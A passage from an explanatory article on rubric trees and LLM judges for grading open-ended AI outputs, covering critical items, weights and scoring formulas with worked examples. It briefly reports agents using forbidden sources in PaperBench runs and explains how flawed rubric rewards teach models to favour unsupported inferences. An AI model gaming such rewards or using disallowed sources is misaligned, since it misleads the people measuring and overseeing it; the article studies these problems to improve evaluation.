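# Grading open-ended model outputs with rubric trees and LLM judges: weights, critical items and early stopping

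## What a rubric tree is and why graders use one

A rubric tree is a way to grade work that has no single correct form, such as a long research report or an edited slide deck. Its author breaks the question "is this answer good?" into narrower questions until each can be answered yes or no. A large language model usually answers the narrowest questions, and a fixed rule combines the answers into one score. Researchers use rubric trees to compare AI systems and to train them.

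Many earlier tests avoided the difficulty by asking for short answers. A typical example is BrowseComp, a 2025 set of fact-finding questions from OpenAI. A system may have to search hundreds of web pages, but its final answer is a short string that a grader can compare with a stored one. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how later benchmarks moved from such questions to open-ended tasks that end in a report. String matching is useless for these tasks because two good answers may hardly share a sentence. In the web-search tasks of *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), answers run from hundreds to thousands of words, and a correct answer can change from week to week because a shop's stock changes.

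If a language model gives only an overall mark, say seven out of ten, a reader can't tell whether the missing three points stand for a wrong price or a clumsy paragraph. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) argues for separate criteria because a reader can audit a score built from named criteria, but must take a single preference score on trust. Pass/fail grading has a different defect, since it gives a half-finished slide deck the same result as an untouched one. Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PPT-Eval* that today's agents (programs in which a model acts by clicking, typing or running code) often finish only part of a task.

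### The parts of a tree

Suppose someone asks an assistant to recommend a restaurant for a birthday dinner on Friday, for a party in which one guest is allergic to nuts. The user also wants the restaurant's phone number, a place to park and the price of parking. A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading the answer, and a rubric tree arranges them by breadth:

- The answer lets the user plan the dinner
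  - The restaurant suits the party (critical)
    - It is open on Friday evening (critical)
    - It serves a main course without nuts (critical)
  - The phone number is correct (non-critical)
  - The parking advice is usable (non-critical, sequential)
    - The car park is within ten minutes' walk
    - The evening charge is correct

The five lines with nothing beneath them are the leaves. An LLM judge, which is a large language model used as a grader, reads the answer and decides each leaf, often with access to a source such as the restaurant's web page. Each decision is called a verdict and usually counts as 1 or 0. The other three lines are internal nodes. A program, not the judge, computes their scores from the scores of the lines below them.

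A critical item is a leaf or node whose failure sets its parent's score to zero. If the restaurant is closed on Friday, the suitability node scores zero, and because that node is also critical, so does the whole answer. An accurate phone number then earns no credit, which seems right because the user has no use for it. A non-critical item adds partial credit, so a wrong phone number loses only its own share of the score.

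The parking node is sequential, which means its children are ordered and once one fails, the later ones fail too. If the answer names a car park an hour away, the parking charge fails even if the figure is right. Gou and colleagues give the example of a task to find a certain paper and then its first author's email address, which is useless if the paper is wrong. Under their rule, an answer that gets everything right except the parking charge would score 0.75, because it loses half the parking credit but keeps full credit for the phone number.

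### Three graders from 2025

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in April 2025, is an early and very large example of tree-based grading. It tests AI agents on replicating 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The agent reads the paper and writes the code, and the graders run the code on a fresh machine. The team started each tree with the paper's main contributions and divided them until they estimated that an expert could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total, and the largest tree has 2,551 nodes. An original author helped write each paper's rubric.

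Every node in these trees carries a weight that reflects its importance relative to its siblings, regardless of difficulty. One reason to prefer a tree to a long list is that the rubric's writers set the balance between contributions higher up the tree, so a contribution that needs 400 checks does not automatically outweigh one that needs 40. Some leaves concern whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper, so an agent earns some credit for sound code that never produced a result. The best agent in the original tests averaged 21.0%. PaperBench has no critical items, so failing a leaf loses only that leaf's share of the score.

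Gou and colleagues, at Ohio State University and Amazon, added critical and sequential nodes in June 2025. Their benchmark has 130 web-search tasks. The tasks and grading scripts together took at least 1,000 hours of human work. The average tree has 50 nodes, 34 of them leaves, and the largest has 603 nodes. The leaves cover whether the answer meets the request and whether the web pages it cites support its claims.

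One of their tasks, a request for five pieces of furniture within a budget, illustrates the additions. Each piece has its own non-critical branch, and every requirement inside the wardrobe's branch is critical. A wardrobe that breaks one requirement therefore scores zero, since the user would not buy it, but the other four pieces keep their credit. The budget is a separate critical item. The tree's second advantage over a list is that it limits how far a critical failure spreads. In a flat list, a serious failure can only deduct some points or fail the whole answer.

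Grading with rubric trees gives two summary figures for a system. The partial score is the average tree score over all tasks, and the full-success rate is the share of tasks with a perfect score. OpenAI Deep Research, the best of the ten systems in the original comparison, had a partial score of 0.54 and a full-success rate of 0.28, so much of its credit came from answers that were only partly correct.

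HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025) uses flat lists of criteria instead of a tree. Its 5,000 health conversations have 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Medmarks* (2026). The median conversation has 11 criteria. Each is worth between −10 and 10 points, and negative values penalise undesirable behaviour, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) later reused the lists to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results.

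*ClinConsensus* (2026) classes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory, which means that credit on one criterion can make up for failure on another. For example, an answer about chest pain that never tells the patient to call an ambulance loses the points for that advice but keeps any it earned for clear wording and sensible questions. If the ambulance advice were a critical item, the same answer would score zero, which is probably a better measure of its value to the patient. But the entire score would then depend on one verdict, and a judge that misread one sentence could give zero to an otherwise good answer.

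### Why checking can be easier than answering

All of this assumes that a grader can decide the leaves more easily than a system can produce the answer. Gou and colleagues call this the generation-verification asymmetry. Answers vary with the system and the day, but the person who sets the task knows in advance what it calls for and can write the criteria before any answer exists. The difference in effort can be large. When people attempted 30 of the tasks by hand, they needed 18 minutes and 110 web pages on average. To check a single claim, the judge usually needs only the page that the answer cites. (The check presumes that the page is truthful, which the benchmark does not test.)

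In PaperBench, checking one leaf takes minutes, while replicating a paper takes an expert at least several days. But a tree has about 416 leaves on average, and Starace and colleagues found that grading a single attempt could take a human expert tens of hours. Because human grading took so long, they built an LLM judge, which cost about $66 per submission, though how far to trust its verdicts is a separate question.

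Some requests don't have this advantage. Gou and colleagues excluded vague and highly subjective queries, and their guidelines told task writers to avoid words such as "good", "effective" and "better". Task writers were also told to avoid "cheapest" and "list all" unless the answer could be checked against a fixed source. These last two terms are clear, but to confirm that a product is the cheapest anywhere, the grader would have to repeat the search.

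*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional computer work, makes a similar distinction. It gives "design a role-playing game with monsters" as an example of a task with no checkable target. Reproducing a particular existing game is acceptable, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. The benchmark excludes any task for which the only proposed test is to ask a model whether the result looks right. These exclusions are sensible, but they mean we can't tell from a high score whether a system would be useful for open-ended requests, such as suggesting a good holiday.

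Rubric trees can also be used for open-ended reports, but their leaves then become matters of opinion again. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a project to train research agents, gave every such report the same four top-level criteria: instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. Below these, the judge reads the report beside a reference report and marks both from 0 to 10 on each criterion, instead of giving yes-or-no verdicts. The team had first tried marking reports alone on a three-step scale, but about half of the scores came out close to perfect. The tree still organises the judgement, but comparison with a reference largely replaces plain checks.

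### Measuring systems and training them

In 2026 graders of this kind serve two purposes. The first is measurement. Gandhi and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, Microsoft and elsewhere, adapted the tree with critical items to 120 PowerPoint tasks, but softened the rule that zeroes a score, because that rule hid partial progress. Claude 4.5 Opus, the strongest model they tested, completed 45% of the tasks perfectly and averaged 0.57, while people completed 80% perfectly and averaged 0.90. In *Agents' Last Exam*, which has 1,490 task instances across 55 fields of work, the most common pattern is a gate, in which critical items decide whether any other credit counts, followed by a quality score. For example, instructions for a cutting machine earn credit for the accuracy of the cut surface only if they are free of tool collisions. Flat lists also remain in use. Wang and colleagues grade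 203 research tasks with 4,014 weighted criteria and no gate.

The second purpose is training. In reinforcement learning from rubric scores, the model being trained writes several answers to the same request, a judge scores each one against the rubric, and the training algorithm makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The rubric score, or reward, replaces an exact check, such as comparison with a known solution to a mathematics problem, so this kind of training is possible on tasks without one.

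Xie and colleagues trained their research agents this way, with trees that language models wrote and checked automatically. A tree suited them because its partial score separates a nearly complete answer from a hopeless one, while a right-or-wrong reward would treat both as failures. Several members of the team had also worked on *Mind2Web 2*, which kept the grading scripts for 120 of its 130 tasks private, partly to stop others from using them as training rewards. Large commercial developers also use rubrics in training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all Chinese models. Those reports describe the practice only partly, so it is hard to say how many of these developers use trees or gates.

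A grader that is good enough for evaluation may not be good enough for training. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, argue that a judging error in an evaluation only adds noise to a fixed set of answers, while a systematic error in training becomes an incentive. They understate the problem in evaluation, where a judge that favours long answers is biased towards whichever system writes them, but they are right about training. *ImpossibleRubrics* describes a medical question whose supplied evidence included no trials of whether a treatment prevents infection. The honest answer was that the evidence could not support a probability, yet the machine-written rubric gave more credit to an answer with an unsupported inference. In a benchmark, this error makes one mark wrong, but in training the model gets the higher reward each time it makes such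 an inference and learns to make more of them.

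## Writing the tree and deciding what is critical

A rubric writer works down from the request, usually before any answer exists. They state what the user needs and divide that need into parts until a judge could decide each part from named evidence. They mark the nodes as critical, non-critical or sequential last, because the marks depend on how the parts relate.

### From the request to the leaves

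The top line should describe what a good answer would let the user do. For the birthday dinner, the top line was that the user could plan the evening. In PaperBench, the top line is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions, and the lines further down describe specific outcomes, such as a certain language model having been trained with the settings in the paper's appendix.

Two tests help when dividing a node into children. Starace and colleagues required that any attempt which satisfies all of a node's children also satisfies the node itself, because otherwise grading only the leaves would not be enough. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, add the reverse test in the instructions for their automatic rubric writer, which require each child to be a necessary part of its parent. A live band might improve the dinner, but a restaurant can suit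 the party without one, so the band doesn't belong under that node.

A criterion can stop being divided when the judge has a definite place to look for evidence. In PaperBench, the judge gets the source code if a leaf is about whether the code looks correct; the code and the run's log if it is about whether the code ran; and the log and output files if it is about results. In Mind2Web 2, the evidence is usually the answer or one web page it cites, though a few leaves use a tool such as Google Maps to check a distance. By this standard, "the menu has a main course under £20" can be a leaf, but "the restaurant is good value" needs further dividing because no page can show whether it is true.

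How finely to divide the tree also depends on the judge. Starace and colleagues expect that more reliable judges will allow coarser leaves, which would take much less work to write.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different stopping rule. Two models write a total of eight sample answers, and a later step splits any criterion that more than two of them satisfy, because it is considered too broad to separate good answers from better ones. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 in three rounds. This rule works for ranking answers but not for writing critical items. If all eight answers name a restaurant that is open on Friday, checking for this doesn't help rank them, but the check is already as narrow as it needs to be. Shen and colleagues also warn that repeated splitting can produce criteria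 that describe quirks of the sample answers, so their program stops after it has rejected 15 proposals as overlapping or misleading.

### Marking the nodes

*Mind2Web 2* allows partial credit only where partial work is real progress and has some value for the user. If it is reasonable and practical to expect a web source for a statement, it also requires that the check of whether the source supports the statement be critical.

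One benchmark task asks for two English datasets of questions about images, each with more than a million rows and a certain kind of metadata, and each from a research group at a US university. One person who attempted it offered a dataset from the University of Waterloo, in Canada. The dataset was large enough and had the metadata, but the user had no use for it. Under the usefulness rule, the tree should therefore follow the same pattern as in the furniture task. Each requirement should be critical within its branch, because a dataset that fails one is of no use, and the branches should be non-critical, because one suitable dataset is still worth having. An answer with one suitable dataset and the Waterloo one would then score 0.5.

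One task asks for the first recorded change that added support for LLaVA, an image-reading model, to a software library, along with the change's ID, date and authors. In the published grading script, the ID must match a stored value and a cited page must show the ID. Both checks are critical, and the checks on the date and authors come later in a sequence. An answer with the right ID, date and authors but no supporting page therefore scores zero.

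This is severe, since the user could act on the right ID even without a source. The argument for it is that the user can't tell a correct unsupported statement from an invented one, and invention was common. In a sample of answers to 30 tasks, OpenAI Deep Research gave a bad link, or a claim its source did not support, in 23% of tasks. The other four systems did so in at least half. The rule makes sense for search systems, where citing sources is part of the job, but an author grading translations or packing lists has no reason to copy it.

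Reasonable graders would disagree about another part of the same task. The user asks for a link to each author's profile on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but the script marks the link as non-critical, with the comment "nice to have but not essential". A stricter grader could object that the user explicitly asked for the link, while a more lenient one could answer that finding the name is the hard part and that anyone can find the profile from it.

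Under the script, a correct name without a link earns zero, as if the link were critical, so the script does not give the lenient result. The checks on the name are critical, and the link is the only non-critical leaf beside them, so under the benchmark's formula the link alone sets the score once the name is right. To give half credit for the name, the writer would have to make the author's node sequential, with the name first and the link second, and make both non-critical.

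So order and importance are separate decisions. Xie and colleagues give their tree-writing model an example much like the paper-and-email task, with a sequential parent and two non-critical steps. In that example, a response that gets only the paper right earns half the credit. If both steps were critical, it would earn nothing. A sequence is also a crude way to record dependence, because it assumes that each child needs all the earlier ones. Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics could use a graph to show which requirements depend on which.

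*CAP* (2026), a benchmark of browsing tasks that span several websites, uses a language model to mark the critical nodes. The model looks for prerequisites, meaning nodes whose failure makes later results invalid. That definition leaves out some essential requirements. In the furniture task, nothing else depends on the budget, but a shopping list that exceeds it is no use to the buyer. A safer test is whether the user could still use the answer if that part were wrong.

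Marking items as critical is partly a matter of judgement, even with good rules. A reviewer who had not worked on the *Mind2Web 2* scripts examined 15 of the trees and accepted them all, but suggested stricter partial credit in two. This approval is weak evidence that the marks are right, because the reviewer was told to accept any tree that was logical and fitted the task.

### Who writes the tree

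For PaperBench, two research engineers drafted each paper's tree and revised it through several internal reviews. One of the paper's original authors then checked the tree under a formal agreement, often over several rounds. The author's clarifications went into an addendum that the AI agents receive with the paper. Each paper took several weeks and many tens of hours of labour. The team contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would take part, and had difficulty training other people to write trees of the same quality.

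Starace and colleagues also tried having language models write the rubrics. OpenAI's o1 was very good at understanding and summarising papers, but the models they tried struggled to write a reliable rubric from start to finish, and the drafts were so complex that people found them hard to review. Models have improved greatly since those tests in early 2025.

For *Mind2Web 2*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted each grading script, including the tree, and people corrected it. The model worked from the task description, the design rules and a list of common mistakes. A program then ran the script on a real answer with every check set to pass and returned any error messages to the model. This test exposes faults in the code but not in the criteria. The model then reviewed its own script several times against a checklist.

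Trained annotators corrected the scripts in two stages. They first read every script to check whether the tree was correct, complete and practical. Trees that mixed sequential and parallel parts typically needed careful changes by hand. The annotators then ran each script on one answer from each of six randomly chosen systems and looked for mistakes and for unusual answers that deserved credit. They had instructions to fix only serious errors, to avoid overfitting the script to those six answers.

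The 1,000 hours of work on the benchmark amount to about eight per task, including the time to invent and test the tasks. This looks like much less time than PaperBench needed, but the trees are also much smaller, and the work comes to about 14 minutes per leaf. If "many tens of hours" means 60, PaperBench took about nine minutes per leaf, although many of its leaves probably repeat one check for different experimental settings. So it isn't clear that the generated drafts saved much human time.

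The better reason for PaperBench's method is that its engineers lacked knowledge that the papers' authors had. Those authors know best which of their experiments matter, and a fluent draft from a model could mislead a reviewer who knows less. By contrast, someone who wants five pieces of furniture can easily see whether a tree captures the request.

By 2026 some projects generated their trees automatically. The generator in *CAP* starts from a list of the actions and visual details that a task should cover and creates at least one leaf for each to avoid omissions. Xie and colleagues set the tree's depth and width in advance because their system generates the task along with the tree, and a larger tree makes the task more complex. Their trees have two to six layers, and the widest layer ranges from at most three nodes to 12 or more.

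### Trees against flat lists

An author could skip the hierarchy and write the leaves as a list. Qian and colleagues tested whether the hierarchy helps a model find the criteria that experts would include. They used 1,500 requests for which experts had already written criteria, half from HealthBench and half from RubricBench, which covers subjects from coding to safety.

One model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote a flat list of criteria for each request in a single call. It also built a tree by dividing the request into branches and then deciding whether to divide each branch again. Because a tree needs several calls, a third condition repeated the flat generation the same number of times and averaged the results. Another model then judged what share of the expert criteria each rubric fully covered, and what share of the generated criteria were new, meaning valid and relevant but not on the experts'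 list.

| Judge | Measure | Flat list | Flat lists, equal calls | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA | Expert criteria covered | 52.17% | 56.78% | 57.39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA | New criteria | 9.69% | 9.16% | 11.46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Expert criteria covered | 42.11% | 41.13% | 43.90% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | New criteria | 22.37% | 25.09% | 27.49% |

With the DeepSeek judge, the trees covered about five points more than the single lists but only 0.61 points more than the repeated ones. With the Llama judge, they covered 2.77 points more than the repeated lists. Qian and colleagues conclude that extra calls can't explain the trees' advantage, but their experiment doesn't settle this, because they averaged the repeated lists instead of merging them. An average gives roughly the coverage of one typical list, since no list can fill the gaps in another. Merging the lists and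 deleting duplicates would be the natural way to use the extra calls, and the merged list might cover as much as a tree.

The 4.61-point rise in coverage from averaging with the DeepSeek judge is also odd, since both flat conditions use the same method. This unexplained rise is far larger than the trees' margin over the repeated lists with that judge. The trees' lead in new criteria is more convincing, at more than two points over the repeated lists with both judges. A tree probably helps a model find criteria, but only slightly.

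### Choosing criteria by how they behave

Even a well-written criterion can be useless if every answer passes it or judges disagree about it. Qian and colleagues therefore tried choosing criteria by testing them on sample answers. For each of 750 requests from RubricBench, they used three models of different ability to prepare two strong, two middling and two weak answers. Two judges scored all six answers on each candidate criterion. A program then gave priority to criteria whose scores varied between answers and on which the judges agreed.

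The team measured the results on a separate pair of answers to each request, where people had recorded which answer they preferred. In the table, discrimination is how much a criterion's score differs between the two answers, and disagreement is how much that score varies between judges.

| How the criteria were chosen | Discrimination | Disagreement | Invalid choices | Preferred answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
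| Written directly | 0.5105 | 0.2749 | not applicable | 48.07% |
| Written with instructions to be valid, discriminating and stable | 0.5207 | 0.2726 | 0% | 48.44% |
| Behaviour on sample answers | 0.5450 | 0.2510 | 17.84% | 49.00% |
| Screening for meaning, then behaviour | 0.5295 | 0.2626 | 0% | 49.93% |

Instructions alone made little difference. Choosing by behaviour gave the best discrimination and the least disagreement, but 17.84% of the choices were invalid, for example because they weakened or duplicated a requirement. If strong models tend to give more examples, a criterion that demands three examples will separate strong answers from weak ones even when the user asked for one. Screening for meaning first removed the invalid choices but kept only about half of each gain. On average, no method picked the preferred answer more than half the time, the rate expected by chance.

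The team combined the two steps in ARTS-Hybrid, a program that writes a rubric by searching through possible trees. It gives each undivided node a priority of I × 0.85^d, where I is the node's importance from 1 to 5 and d is its depth. A node of importance 5 at depth 2 has a priority of 3.6, so it comes before a node of importance 3 at depth 1, which has 2.55. If the node contains a single checkable requirement, it becomes a leaf. Otherwise a model proposes possible children, and the program combines them into alternative sets. It rejects any set that is unclear, irrelevant, incomplete or repetitive, and scores the rest on the six sample answers:

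J = 0.25D + 0.30A + 0.45S − λR

D measures how much the set's scores vary between answers, and A measures how closely the two judges agree on each score. S measures how close the two judges are in the amount their scores vary. R is the strongest correlation between any two children, and it is penalized by a factor λ of 0.05 or 0.10. The set with the highest J becomes the node's children. S has the largest weight but the least influence, because it stays close to 1 when scores are between 0 and 1.

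The search allows at most three levels and 16 leaves. After a final check for gaps and duplicates, a model assigns a weight directly to each leaf. The finished rubric is therefore a weighted list without critical items. The tree helps to find the criteria but isn't used for scoring.

On five of six test sets, ARTS-Hybrid picked the better of two answers more often than any of four rival methods. The gain over a judge with no rubric ranged from about one point on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, to ten points on Chat-Hard. Screening for meaning mattered more than the sample answers. On one set of chat questions, accuracy fell from 64.34% to 50.39% without the screening, and to 58.14% without the sample answers. On another set, accuracy rose slightly without the sample answers. An author who has time for only one step should screen for meaning.

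### Common faults

A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than no rubric at all. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, and it picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric. Its accuracy fell to 42.9% with a rubric it had written from the request alone, but rose to 66.8% when it could see sample answers while writing the rubric.

One common fault is putting two requirements in one leaf. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a student asks about the purpose of an article and how it connects to Chapter One and the Prologue of *Hidden Figures*. A directly written rubric has one leaf for both connections, so under yes-or-no grading, an answer that explains only the first gets either full credit for that leaf or none. ARTS-Hybrid gave each connection its own leaf. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) reports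 higher relevance scores for merged criteria than for separate ones, so automatic checks can miss this fault.

The directly written rubric also requires at least two supporting words or phrases and complete sentences, although the student set no such conditions. An answer could lose credit for not meeting them even if it did everything the student asked.

Splitting a leaf can create overlap, as in ARTS-Hybrid's rubric for the same request. One leaf covers details that support the Chapter One connection, and another covers evidence for the connections in general. An answer with no evidence about Chapter One fails both, so it loses credit twice for one omission, and how much it loses depends on the weights.

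Marking a matter of taste as critical lets one debatable verdict decide the whole score. Suppose a user asks for a chart of new sales figures, and the tree has a critical leaf for whether the slide looks balanced. If the judge dislikes the layout, a correct chart scores zero. Gandhi and colleagues avoid this in their PowerPoint tasks by marking only core requirements as critical, so style and subjective visual checks are non-critical. They also treat checks for unrequested changes as non-critical, which is harder to defend, because an agent that damages another slide may do more harm than one that fails to add the chart.

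Missing criteria are the hardest fault to see, because every criterion that is present may be sound. In the birthday-dinner tree, for example, no leaf covers whether the restaurant has a free table, so an answer that recommends a fully booked restaurant could get a perfect score. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* also reports that the criteria remaining in incomplete rubrics still looked sound individually.

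*Rubricon* (2026) describes a procedure for finding such gaps. A model writes an answer that satisfies the whole rubric, a reviewer lists what the answer still lacks, and a model turns the valid omissions into new criteria. The instructions exclude omissions that matter only to that particular answer. For the dinner, a reviewer might notice that the answer never confirms a table and doesn't mention the chosen restaurant's dress code. Only the table should become a leaf, because any user would need one and most restaurants don't have a dress code. The procedure misses any gap the reviewer overlooks, so the author still needs to test the finished tree on real answers.

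## Computing the score from weights and critical items

Once the judge has decided every leaf, a program computes each parent's score from its children's, one level at a time, and the root's score is the score of the answer. The same verdicts can give very different totals under different rules for combining scores, so the rubric's author has to choose the rule as carefully as the criteria.

### Averages, penalties and gates

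PaperBench has the simplest rule. Starace and colleagues give every parent the weighted average of its children's scores:

s(v) = Σ w(u) × s(u) / Σ w(u)

Here s(v) is the score of node v, and both sums run over its children u, each with a weight w(u). The formula multiplies each child's score by its weight, adds the results and divides by the total weight. If a child of weight 3 scores 1 and its only sibling, of weight 1, scores 0, the parent scores 0.75. Only the ratio between siblings' weights matters, so weights of 30 and 10 would give the same result.

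The benchmark also applies two rules outside this formula. The agent must supply a script that runs its entire replication, and a submission without one fails every leaf that checks whether code ran or whether results match. The team also set the score to zero when an agent had used a forbidden source, such as the original authors' code, which happened in 10 of 646 runs. With an average alone, an agent that broke this rule would keep the credit it had earned elsewhere.

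Flat lists with penalties need a different formula. In lists like HealthBench's, each criterion i is worth p(i) points, and p(i) is negative if the criterion describes a fault:

s = Σ p(i) × x(i) / (sum of the positive points), with any result below 0 raised to 0

The value x(i) is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise. The numerator adds the points, positive and negative, for the criteria the answer meets, and the denominator is the most points any answer could earn. Suppose three good features are worth 5, 8 and 7 points, and a dangerous recommendation is worth −10. An answer with the first two features and the dangerous recommendation scores (5 + 8 − 10)/20 = 0.15. Without the 8-point feature, it would score −0.25, which the program raises to 0.

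This adjustment, called clipping, also affects the average over many answers. If one answer scores −0.25 and another 0.75, the average is 0.375 when the program clips each score before averaging, but 0.25 when it clips only the average. Clipping each score keeps it between 0 and 1, but a bad answer and a far worse one can then both get 0.

*Mind2Web 2* puts the gate inside the formula. It gives a node v one of three scores:

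- s(v) = 0 if any critical child scores below 1
- s(v) = the mean score of the non-critical children, if every critical child scores 1 and there are non-critical children
- s(v) = 1 in all other cases, such as when every child is critical and every one scores 1

Critical children determine whether a node receives the mean score of its other children, but their own scores are not included in that mean. The benchmark excludes them because they usually represent basic requirements rather than stages of progress. An answer that meets every critical requirement and fails everything else therefore scores 0, the same as an answer that fails everything. A rubric author who thinks the basics deserve some credit has to change the scoring, for example by including the critical children in the mean.

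The mean in this formula is unweighted. In the furniture task, each of the five pieces counts for a fifth of the score, whether it is a wardrobe or a lamp. To add weights, replace the mean with a weighted average over the non-critical children only:

s(v) = Σ w(u) × s(u) / Σ w(u), for non-critical u

The average is weighted according to the developer notes in the *Mind2Web 2* code repository. But the sample script in the paper sets no weights, and with equal weights the two formulas give the same score.

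Some gates are milder. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) includes one that caps the score when a specified failure occurs. Gandhi and colleagues average the scores on the critical items and subtract a limited penalty for failures on the other items.

Some graders also convert the tree's score into a comparison. For open-ended reports, Xie and colleagues compute a weighted tree score J for both the new report and a reference report, and then combine the two:

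score = J(new) / (J(new) + J(reference))

Two reports with equal tree scores give 0.5. A new report with a tree score of 0.6 gets 0.43 against a reference with 0.8, and even a perfect report would get only 0.56 against that reference. For training, the team kept open-ended reports that scored at least 0.475, which means their tree scores were at least 90% of the reference's. A score on this scale therefore can't be compared with an ordinary tree score.

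### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for a plan for a day trip by train to a museum on Sunday. The tree has six leaves:

- The plan works for a day trip to the museum
  - A: The museum is open on Sunday (critical)
  - B: The trains are usable (non-critical, weight 3)
    - b1: The outward train runs on Sunday (critical)
    - b2: The return train runs on Sunday (critical)
  - C: The costs are correct (non-critical, weight 2)
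    - c1: The museum ticket price is correct (non-critical)
    - c2: The train fare is correct (non-critical)
  - D: The museum's phone number is correct (non-critical, weight 1)

An answer gets everything right except the return train and the fare, so only b2 and c2 fail. Under the gated rule with weights, B scores 0 because one of its critical children failed. C scores 0.5 and D scores 1. A passed, so the root's score is the weighted average of the other three:

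(3 × 0 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 6 = 2/6 = 0.33

With an unweighted mean, the score would be (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.50, so the weights alone cost this answer 0.17.

A flat list without weights gives the share of leaves passed, which is 4/6 = 0.67. An ungated tree, like PaperBench's, needs a weight for A, and 3 seems reasonable because the opening day matters at least as much as the trains. B now scores 0.5, since one of its two leaves passed:

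(3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 9 = 6.5/9 = 0.72

The second column of results shows what happens if the museum is also closed on Sunday, so that A fails too.

| Rule | b2 and c2 fail | A, b2 and c2 fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gated tree | 0.33 | 0 |
| Flat list, share of leaves passed | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Ungated tree, with A at weight 3 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

If the museum is closed, zero is the most sensible score, because the user has no reason to take the train or ring the museum. The other case is harder to judge. A reader would take 0.72 to mean a nearly finished plan, but anyone who followed it would be stranded in the evening. A score of 0.33 includes no credit for the outward train, even though a user who noticed the problem could keep that train and look up another one home. An author who regards the outward train as progress should make b1 and b2 non-critical. B would then score 0.5,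 and the gated score would rise to 3.5/6 = 0.58.

If every weight is positive, all three rules give a score of 1 when every leaf passes and only then. The full-success rate therefore doesn't depend on the weights or on which items are critical, provided that the verdicts stay the same. OpenAI Deep Research's full-success rate of 0.28 on *Mind2Web 2* would be the same if every critical item had been non-critical. Its partial score of 0.54 would have stayed the same or risen, because making a critical item non-critical never lowers a score. If a critical child failed, the parent already had the lowest possible score, and if all the critical children passed, they would add full marks to the average.

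### Effective weight

A leaf's effective weight is its share of the total score. In an ungated tree, we find it by dividing each weight on the path from the root to the leaf by the total weight of that node and its siblings, and multiplying the results. B has 3 of the 9 units of weight at the top level, and b2 has half the weight within B, so b2's effective weight is 3/9 × 1/2 = 1/6.

The root's score contains the term (3/9) × s(B), and s(B) is half of b1's score plus half of b2's, so substituting the second formula into the first multiplies b2's score by 1/6. Repeating this for every node turns the tree into a weighted list of leaves, and the score is the sum of the effective weights of the leaves that passed. The answer above lost 1/6 for the return train and 1/9 for the fare, which leaves 0.72, as before.

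Once the weights are fixed, a weighted list of leaves can produce the same score as an ungated tree. The tree helps in setting the weights, as in PaperBench. If two contributions each carry half the total weight, and one has 400 equally weighted leaves while the other has 40, each leaf carries 1/800 of the total in the first and 1/80 in the second.

Some changes to a tree alter the effective weights in ways that are easy to miss. Adding a third cost under C lowers the fare's effective weight from 1/9 to 2/27, even though the fare's own weight hasn't changed. Splitting the phone number into two leaves, one for the area code and one for the rest, keeps their combined weight at 1/9, but in an unweighted flat list the same split would raise it from 1/6 to 2/7. Printing the effective weight of every leaf is an easy way to find a trivial leaf that counts for more than an important one.

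A leaf in a gated tree has no fixed effective weight, because how much the score drops when it fails depends on the other verdicts. The last column of the table below gives the drop when only that leaf fails.

| Leaf | Flat list | Ungated tree | Gated tree, if only this leaf fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: museum open | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| b1: outward train | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| b2: return train | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
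| c1: ticket price | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| c2: train fare | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| D: phone number | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The first two columns of numbers add up to 1, apart from rounding, while the last adds up to 2.5 because losses in a gated tree can overlap. Once the return train fails its check, a wrong outward train doesn't lower the score any further, and once the museum is closed, no other failure has any effect.

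In the table, making A critical also raises the value of the phone number from 0.11 in the ungated tree to 0.17 in the gated one, because A no longer takes a share of the average. Marking any item as critical makes the remaining non-critical items count for more in answers that pass the gate. If a tree had ten critical leaves and one trivial non-critical leaf, every answer that passed the gate would score 0 or 1 based on the trivial leaf alone.

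The number of critical leaves inside a branch doesn't change the branch's weight. In the furniture task, the wardrobe is worth 0.2 whether it has three critical requirements or ten. With ten, the system has more ways to lose the same 0.2, so adding critical leaves can make a benchmark much harder without changing its weights.

Setting the weights requires judgement. Starace and colleagues assigned theirs by hand. For open-ended reports, Xie and colleagues have a language model propose the weights three times and average the results. Averaging reduces random variation between attempts, but it can't correct a consistent preference in the model, such as giving too much weight to length.

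### When a weight can act as a veto

An author might prefer to avoid gates and give an essential item a large weight instead, expecting that no answer could pass without it. Whether this works depends on the pass mark. Let the weights sum to 1, and let an answer pass if it scores at least t. The best possible answer that fails item j passes everything else, so it scores 1 − w(j). Failing item j therefore ensures an overall fail only if

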